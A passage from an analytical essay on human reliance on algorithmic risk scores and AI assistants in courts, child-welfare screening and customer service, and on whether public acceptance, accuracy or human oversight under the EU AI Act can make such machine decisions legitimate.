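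Stevenson and Doleac think that a low score gave judges political cover. Judges told them that releasing someone who commits another crime damages a judge more than jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who can point to a low score takes less of a risk by being lenient. The researchers call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender who featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. They did not test it directly, but it explains the fall better than the idea that judges had learned sex offenders were less dangerous than they thought. The score only ranked offenders against one another, so it gave judges no estimate of how many would reoffend.

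A change in Kentucky's bail rules provides better evidence. The state has used formal risk assessments since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, so its judges already had risk predictions. From June 2011, when a defendant's predicted risk was below a cut-off, judges also received a recommendation not to set money bail, which a defendant has to post to get out of jail. The economist Alex Albright could therefore separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction by comparing how decisions changed above and below the cut-off.

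In Albright's analysis, the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50 per cent, although it told judges nothing new about a defendant's risk. Albright attributes the increase to judges receiving less blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation. If so, judges may rely on a machine to reduce their blame, without trusting it any more than before. This motive is easy to miss in laboratory experiments, where participants seldom have a public reputation to protect.

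*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of risk scores. It points out that using a score that misrepresents risk can undermine an official's legitimacy.

### Race and bail in Kentucky

Albright found that when the new recommendations were lenient, Kentucky's judges departed from them more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges interpreted a "moderate risk" label as low risk when defendants were white and as higher risk when they were Black.

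Defendants with the same score can still have different cases, and some judges may have responded to information about the alleged crime. But such differences could explain why the racial gap widened after the recommendations began only if they changed in June 2011.

Part of the gap arose because judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants were more likely to come before a judge who followed them. Training individual judges to treat defendants with equal scores equally would not reduce this part of the gap.

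Judges sometimes have good reasons to override a score. Kentucky's assessment rated people without a permanent address as more likely to miss court. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed the Kentucky site of a charity called the Bail Project, told The Intercept that her homeless clients returned to court with the organisation's help. A judge who knew about that help would have relevant information that the tool lacked.

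### Whether overrides improve decisions

To judge overrides by their results, researchers need to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. One approach is to study courts that assign cases to judges almost at random. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, so researchers can use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

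*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a study summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that bail judges overrode 12 per cent of an algorithm's recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, meaning that if it had released the same share of defendants, fewer of them would have committed misconduct.

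This is strong evidence of under-reliance if the only purpose of bail is to prevent misconduct. It is weaker if judges also want to spare young people from jail, because an algorithm's better predictions don't show that this aim is wrong. Stevenson and Doleac expect the aim to influence bail as well as sentencing.

Judges also differ more than averages show. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, a RAND report, found that 15 per cent of judges followed fewer than 40 per cent of recommendations to release, while 22 per cent followed more than 70 per cent. Judges who frequently followed them released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, but the defendants who came before these judges were no more likely to reoffend. Whether a defendant is released can therefore depend heavily on how the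 judge feels about the tool.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A fault in a Pennsylvania child-welfare tool gave researchers a rare chance to see how experienced staff respond to incorrect scores, whereas the courts' scores were not known to be wrong in particular cases. Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline began using the tool in August 2016. It scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be in care outside the home or be the subject of another call, and staff used the score to help decide which families to investigate. For the highest-risk calls, the tool also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" label, which meant a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

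For more than a year, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The county disclosed the fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. They examined 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out calls the law required staff to investigate.

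Staff did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it arrived, but changed which ones they chose. Among calls that warranted the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Staff still used their own judgement, though. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls that carried the label, but only 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score, and about 30 per cent of the others. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the first group and only 15 per cent of the second, which suggests that the staff's concern was justified.

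These results are much more encouraging than those of most experiments with planted errors, but staff still investigated more than half of the families labelled by mistake. Outside the highest scores, they also showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. Staff may have preferred to err towards investigating because leaving a child in danger is worse than frightening a family with an unnecessary investigation.

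The recalculated score is also what the tool should have displayed, which may differ from the child's actual risk. It was based partly on information that changed after the call, such as who officials thought had harmed the child. If that information came from an investigation, the investigation itself could have raised the recalculated score, which would make staff look better at spotting errors than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the database fault did.

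Staff may not have realised that the scores were wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which still held the correct information. Someone who gave weight to those facts would disagree with a wrong score more often than with a right one, even without suspecting a fault. Staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. And the tool showed no reasons for its scores, so they had no convenient summary to read instead of the records.

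De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a Maryland study that used a similar accident, in which people miscalculated recommended sentences. For violent offenders, judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. In both places, people who knew their cases resisted some errors more than others.

Discretion affected racial disparities differently in Allegheny County than in Kentucky. After the county began using the tool, the share of calls that staff investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Later research described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that the county's call screeners had reduced the tool's racial disparity by looking at each case as a whole and allowing for the tool's limitations. Removing officials' discretion can therefore increase or reduce bias, depending on how they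 use it.

### Dutch civil servants

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias and prejudice in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

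This suggests that advice from a machine does not make people especially likely to ignore other evidence, at least when they can see that evidence. It does not show that the participants handled wrong advice well, since they could have followed both advisers too much.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's. An agency that buys unbiased software to make its decisions neutral could therefore still make biased ones if its staff accept the advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

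The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It ran soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a risk model that included nationality. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants also differed from the earlier participants in their work and training. They also knew they were answering a survey, whereas Kentucky's judges, who did treat recommendations differently by race, were deciding real cases.

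### An AI assistant for customer service

Companies can sometimes give a system to some workers at random, which courts can't do. In early 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba did this with 5,940 customer-service agents on its shopping site Taobao, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the four-week experiment. About half the agents got an assistant, built on a large language model, that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

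Agents who had the assistant used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats. Nearly 18 per cent of the agents never used it, and 6 per cent used it in every chat.

The company chose at random who got the assistant, but agents chose when to use it, so the researchers estimated the effects of having it and of using it separately. Having the assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. That average includes chats in which agents did not use a suggestion, so the researchers scaled it up and estimated that using the assistant raised ratings by about 0.18 points. Agents also identified problems faster.

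However, customers were as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. The assistant made the service more pleasant without solving more problems, probably because it gave agents no new power to grant refunds or exchanges. A company that looked only at ratings would overestimate how much the assistant had helped.

The average also hid large differences between agents. The researchers divided them into five groups by their earlier ratings:

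| Agents' earlier ratings | Change in rating from having the assistant |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 |

Customers of the best agents also returned slightly more often with the same problem. Some agents who do unusually well one month will do worse the next with or without an assistant, so this result depends on the comparison with similar agents who didn't have one.

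Ni and colleagues think that the assistant disrupted the best agents' work. Agents handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they seem to have spent more time in other chats, leaving customers waiting. The evidence for this extra time is statistically weak, but their replies did become slower. It seems less likely that they followed bad suggestions, because they used the assistant in only 18 per cent of chats, compared with 39 per cent for the weakest agents. Measures of reliance would not detect harm from disruption, because an agent can accept only good suggestions and still serve customers worse.

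The best agents were only slightly more selective than the weakest. They used 19.7 per cent of suggestions that matched the problem they later recorded, and 15.5 per cent of those that did not. The figures for the weakest agents were 40.4 and 37.0 per cent. These gaps may overstate how selective the agents were, since an agent who accepted a wrong diagnosis might then record it as the customer's problem.

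Ni and colleagues compare their results with a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which an AI assistant helped technical-support workers resolve more problems per hour. Less skilled workers gained most there too, but average customer satisfaction hardly changed. Both studies show that AI can partly make up for missing experience, but neither shows that inexperienced workers can tell when it is wrong.

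In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, by Yang and colleagues, savings-bank customers were more willing to follow an AI's advice when a banker had the final say. If bankers are no better at spotting the AI's mistakes than Alibaba's agents were, the customers' extra confidence would be partly misplaced.

### When experience helps

Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which wrong advice misled novices more easily, but experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice. Some of the experts' resistance to wrong advice may therefore come from a general reluctance to take advice.

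The hotline staff did better than that. They changed their decisions when the tool arrived, but still departed from its wrong scores more often than from its right ones. Experience probably helped, and so did being able to check the facts without the tool. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had the whole mammogram in front of them and still did badly when the AI was wrong, but reading an ambiguous image is harder than looking up whether a family has been investigated before.

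Professionals also need time to check an AI's results. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a 2022 field study of radiologists who used AI tools in three hospital departments. In two departments, the radiologists found it so demanding to reconcile the AI's results with their own that they stopped considering the AI's results. Laboratory experiments rarely last long enough for people to give up on a tool.

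Staff who rely on a tool for years may lose the skill they need to overrule it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall.

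Allegheny County's staff had learned to assess calls before they saw any scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who join after the tool's introduction will be as good at disregarding wrong scores, and suggest that these workers may need training in how to use the county's other records.

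## Whether acceptance makes a machine's decision legitimate

A government department could use much of this research to defend its software. Officials act on risk scores, students mostly chose an algorithm over a person to divide their earnings, and readers of German refusal letters thought an automated refusal almost as fair as an official's once it gave specific reasons. The argument from acceptance goes from facts like these to a right to decide:

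1. People follow the machine's decisions and mostly approve of them.
2. People who follow and approve of a decision-maker accept its authority.
3. A decision-maker whose authority people accept is entitled to decide.

The first step is true of some machines. The second infers a belief from behaviour, and the third turns perceived legitimacy into normative legitimacy.

### Reliance without consent

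The third step is appealing because consent can create rights. For example, a patient's consent gives a surgeon the right to operate. Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that when the public authorises somebody to exercise power, this works much like consent. People have to know what they are agreeing to and be able to change their minds, and others have to be able to tell that they have agreed.

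Reliance on a machine seldom meets these conditions. The British officials who check Universal Credit advances don't know which requests the model has referred, so they can't have agreed to let it guide them. Claimants who need an advance to pay the rent can't go to another department instead. The philosopher David Hume objected in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea.

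The people who rely on a machine are often not the people it decides about. An official may be happy to follow a score, but can't consent to it on a claimant's behalf.

The students in Chugunova and Luhan's study came closer to real consent because they chose the algorithm before it divided their money. But they had only two options, and when partners disagreed, one got a decision-maker they had not chosen.

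### Approval of wrong answers and empty explanations

Acceptance is good evidence that a machine decides well only if people accept its good decisions much more readily than its bad ones. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. At those rates, if half of a chatbot's answers were right, an answer that someone followed would have a 54 per cent chance of being right (93 divided by the sum of 93 and 80), up from 50 per cent. An agency whose staff approve nearly all of its software's decisions therefore learns little from those approvals about how well the software decides.

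If legitimacy comes purely from consent, following a machine's output isn't enough to make its decisions legitimate, because following the output doesn't amount to consent. On this view, people who actually consented could perhaps authorise even an incompetent machine, just as voters can elect an incompetent government that still has the right to govern.

Explanations are also a problem because they can raise approval without changing any decisions. The imaginary litigants in the Dublin study became less inclined to appeal after reading about the AI, though the ruling against them was the same. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more without helping them use it better. Lazar distinguishes the feeling of understanding from justified understanding, and points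 out that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory no doubt feel they understand American politics.

Some explanations are valuable whether or not they make people more accepting of a decision. A South African applicant who learns that the software counted a loan as income can produce the loan agreement to show the mistake, even if the explanation makes the applicant angrier.

### Why aversion proves no more

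Opponents of machine decision-makers can make the same mistake in reverse, arguing that a machine judge is illegitimate because people say they want human judges. Some of the pooled results suggest that this aversion depends partly on the design of the study, which can hardly affect a machine's right to decide. People were also less angry at software that discriminated than at managers who did, but this doesn't mean that software has a better right to discriminate.

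Some of the aversion to machine decision-makers may be self-interested. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that privileged majorities may prefer human officials because they expect those officials to be biased in their favour. Danaher doesn't endorse the suggestion, since software can copy human biases. But if Zarsky is even partly right, a poll showing a preference for human officials could reflect a wish to keep an unfair advantage.

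Many political philosophers think that a procedure has to be acceptable to the people it affects to be legitimate. They mean that there must be reasons for it that those people could understand and could not reasonably reject, whether or not most of them like it. One claimant's complaint that she had no way to appeal could count heavily against a system, while a widespread dislike of synthetic voices might count for nothing. Surveys are useful for finding objections, but someone then has to judge whether those objections are good.

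### Compliance and stable institutions

Perceived legitimacy still matters, because even courts and agencies with every right to issue orders can't function if they have to force everybody to obey. Tyler's work in Chicago suggests that people comply more readily with authorities they consider legitimate. Introducing a machine may reduce that cooperation. Students in Protte and Mir Djawadi's study told bigger lies to a machine when they didn't know its rules, though not necessarily because they doubted its legitimacy.

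A government has good reason to worry if people reject its software. If the right to govern depends partly on being able to govern effectively, rejection may even weaken the government's right to use the software. But public acceptance would not necessarily give it that right, and compliance can keep a bad system going. Australia's automated "Robodebt" scheme sent thousands of debt notices to people flagged as having received too much in benefits. Lazar describes how a lawsuit revealed that the scheme relied on an income-averaging rule it should not have applied, and how its errors fell disproportionately on people who could least afford them. Even when people believed a false notice and paid it, the government had no right to the money.

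### Doing better by following

If acceptance doesn't give a machine the right to decide, perhaps competence does. The best-known theory of this kind is the service conception of authority, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz thought authorities exist to serve the people they direct. In his view, a person normally has authority over others if those others would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the person's directives than by working things out alone.

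Raz also thought that a legitimate directive replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. He called it an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, gives the example of a commissioner, whose role is a reason not to act on favouritism when carrying out official duties. The commissioner is supposed to leave a friend's interests out of the decision entirely.

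In the earlier example, the person would have got two more of the hundred cases right by always following the machine than by weighing its advice. On Raz's account, the person therefore seems to have reason to stop weighing the advice and simply follow it.

That authority would vary by type of case. If the person could recognise a type of case in which the machine usually fails, the machine would have no authority over them there, because they would do better to ignore it. The British fraud model, for example, might have a better claim to guide an official on younger claimants than on older ones, provided the official knew about the difference in its performance.

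Even in the easy cases, being right more often isn't quite enough to make a machine's decision legitimate. Hershovitz distinguishes theoretical authority, which concerns what to believe, from practical authority, which concerns what to do. A model that predicts reoffending well is a theoretical authority, but a judge who accepts its prediction may still have good reason to spare a 19-year-old from prison, as Virginia's judges often did. To have practical authority over the judge, the model would have to lead to better sentences, all things considered. Nobody tested that when they measured how well it predicted reconviction.

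The theory works less well for decision subjects. An official's job is to pay honest claimants and refuse fraudulent ones, and an accurate model might well help with that. But claimants have different reasons to act on, such as needing to buy food, and a wrongful refusal doesn't help with any of them. Arguably, claimants also have a duty to support a fair benefits system, which an accurate machine helps them fulfil. That duty might justify the system as a whole to them, but it is a much more strained explanation of why an honest person should accept a mistaken refusal as binding, and it doesn't depend on the machine being a better judge of that person's own affairs. A machine can therefore have a Razian claim to guide its user but a far weaker claim to authority over the person whose case it decides.

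Raz limited what accuracy can justify by adding that, on some matters, it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. For example, a program that was excellent at choosing spouses would still have no authority to decide whom people marry.

### Reasons, equal standing and the chance to contest

Lazar separates three questions about whether power is justified: what someone uses it for, how they use it, and who has the right to use it. Accuracy matters mainly to the first. A wise and kind dictator may make excellent decisions, but people still have good reason to overthrow him because he rules them as inferiors and gives them no part in governing themselves. Lazar therefore rejects the view that competence alone gives anyone a right to govern.

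The obvious reply is that most patients would sensibly choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine has three features that government often lacks: clinical trials can show which treatment works, doctors and patients mostly want the same thing, and patients have grounds to trust their doctors. He gives bail as an example of a decision that such trials can't check. Economists can still estimate how often bail decisions are wrong, but that is little use to a defendant who thinks his own case is one of the errors.

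In Lazar's view, an authority exercises power properly only if it stays within set limits, follows rules that people can know in advance and treats like cases alike. Anyone facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons for it and mount a defence. People also need some way to challenge those in charge and eventually replace them. A machine could decide 99 cases in 100 correctly and meet none of these standards. The person whose case it gets wrong may care more about being able to contest the decision than about the other 99 results.

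The duty to give reasons extends beyond the person affected by a decision. Lazar imagines a town that wants 100 special constables to fine people for dropping litter. A computer picks them at random, tells each of them privately, and keeps no record. A stranger then orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. The stranger may be a constable but can't prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. Citizens have to be able to tell that the people who govern them have the right to do so. An agency therefore owes its explanations mainly to the political community, even when a claimant got the correct result and has no complaint.

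Other critics of Raz focus on accountability. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, quotes one critic's slogan, "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable." A claimant can hold the department to account for using a fraud model, but not the model itself. This suggests that any authority may lie with the department rather than the machine. If the department has the right to decide, the question is whether it may exercise that right by using this software. *Public Conception of Political Authority* draws a related contrast between institutions that act "for us", as Raz's authorities do, and those that act "in our name". A contractor's software could serve claimants well without acting in anybody's name.

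### How much people have to understand

Danaher argues that algorithms threaten legitimacy even when nobody hides them. He uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within it. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in and understand them, and that increasing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

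Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. Shops traditionally keep books with books and kitchenware with kitchenware, so anybody can find their way around. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space. This wastes less room, and every worker can grasp the general idea, but nobody can find anything without the software. Danaher worries that government could change in the same way, with each step looking like a sensible gain in efficiency. He thinks people should be able to scrutinise the factors a program uses to pick out probable tax evaders, and that knowing such a program exists isn't enough.

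Danaher acknowledges that doing without algorithms also has drawbacks. An understaffed tax office may catch far more evasion with an algorithm, and a carefully built one may be less biased than the office's staff. He holds that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures, so better results can sometimes make up for some loss of understanding, though he doesn't say how much better they must be.

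Lazar doesn't think citizens need a technical account of how a complex model works. Human officials can't fully describe their own thinking either, and courts don't ask them to. An agency could instead explain what rules and data it uses, whether a small change in the data would have reversed a decision, and who authorised the system. If Lazar is right, an agency that did so could legitimately use some opaque models. Danaher's stricter standard would rule out more of them, and probably some human experts too.

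*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* challenges Danaher's argument more directly. It argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. One might add the case where people can't appeal a decision because they don't know the grounds for it. The paper also argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant way, so the usual standards of legitimacy may not fit them. But the department that installs the algorithm certainly has duties, and it still has them after delegating the work.

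### Human oversight in European law

Putting an official between the machine and the claimant seems to solve most of these problems, because the official can catch errors, listen to objections and answer for the result. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

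The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, credit scoring, public services and criminal justice. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

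Article 14 of the AI Act also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), it is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and apparently the first that any EU law has named.

None of these rules apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as those above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has given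 itself more time without fixing what is wrong with the Act.

Laux and Ruschemeier identify several weaknesses in the Act that a delay alone won't fix. The Act expressly requires providers to make people aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the offices that use the systems, where managers control the workload and the training. Those offices must assign competent, trained overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty should include making overseers aware of the bias, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it. Awareness may not be enough, since warning the students in Skitka's study about errors of omission and commission reduced only errors of commission. Providers could also protect themselves by encouraging overseers to doubt everything, which would replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

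The duty will be hard to enforce, because one bad decision doesn't prove automation bias and there may be no agreed right answer to compare it with. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss software that shortlists job applicants. Its provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's. From ten women and ten men, the software picks three women and four men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. An overseer who lets the list stand may have deferred to the machine, or may have looked at the candidates and decided the list was fair.

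Article 14 won't apply to some systems, because providers can judge for themselves that a system poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a system meant only to support a decision may still influence it.

European data protection law sets a stricter test of whether a human really decided. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice found that a credit score could count as an automated decision if the lender's final decision depended decisively on it, even though a person at the bank could depart from it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that an office can comply with Article 14 and still be making automated decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's survey respondents were more easily satisfied, even by an official who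 usually relied on the algorithm.

### Oversight by institutions

Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people often can't oversee the algorithms effectively, because they follow wrong output and override correct output. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can buy a bad system, point to the official who signs off on each decision, and leave that official to take the blame. On this view, nominal oversight can be worse than none, because people might have resisted the same system if it had openly made decisions alone.

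Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. To produce that evidence, Britain's benefits department, for instance, might have to plant some honest requests among the referrals and count how many its officials wrongly refused. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argues that regulators should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that the overseers prevent harm in the case at hand.

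The evidence on oversight is not all bad. Allegheny County's hotline staff, for example, resisted some of their tool's errors. This is evidence that human oversight can work, but it is hardly an objection to Green's proposal, under which the county could have presented its results and kept its staff in charge.

A more serious objection is that the proposal could keep a worse system in place. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI do better on average than people alone. If an agency has to go without software because it can't prove that its officials catch the software's mistakes, claimants may end up with more mistakes. Green's first stage could allow for this if the agency could argue that officials who oversee a good algorithm imperfectly still do better than officials working without one. The agency would then be arguing from overall results, and could no longer reassure the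 public that a human will catch the errors.

Officials also do things that aren't measured by testing how well they catch errors. A claimant can tell an official about a bereavement that appears in no database, and a tribunal can make the official explain a refusal. These are reasons to keep officials involved even where they don't improve accuracy, but only if they have the time to listen and the power to change the result.

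Danaher doubts human review for a different reason, which also applies to institutions. Few citizens or judges can assess an algorithm, so they would depend on experts to explain it, and control would pass from the machine to a technical elite. This is less alarming because governments already depend on experts for drug safety and bridge design, but Danaher regards that dependence as a compromise that shouldn't be extended.

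Democratic approval comes much closer to consent than reliance does, because it is public, people can inform themselves beforehand, and they can later withdraw it. But most voters never claim an advance on their benefits, so a majority could knowingly approve a system whose mistakes fall almost entirely on a minority. A family wrongly refused its rent money would still need someone with the power to reconsider its case.
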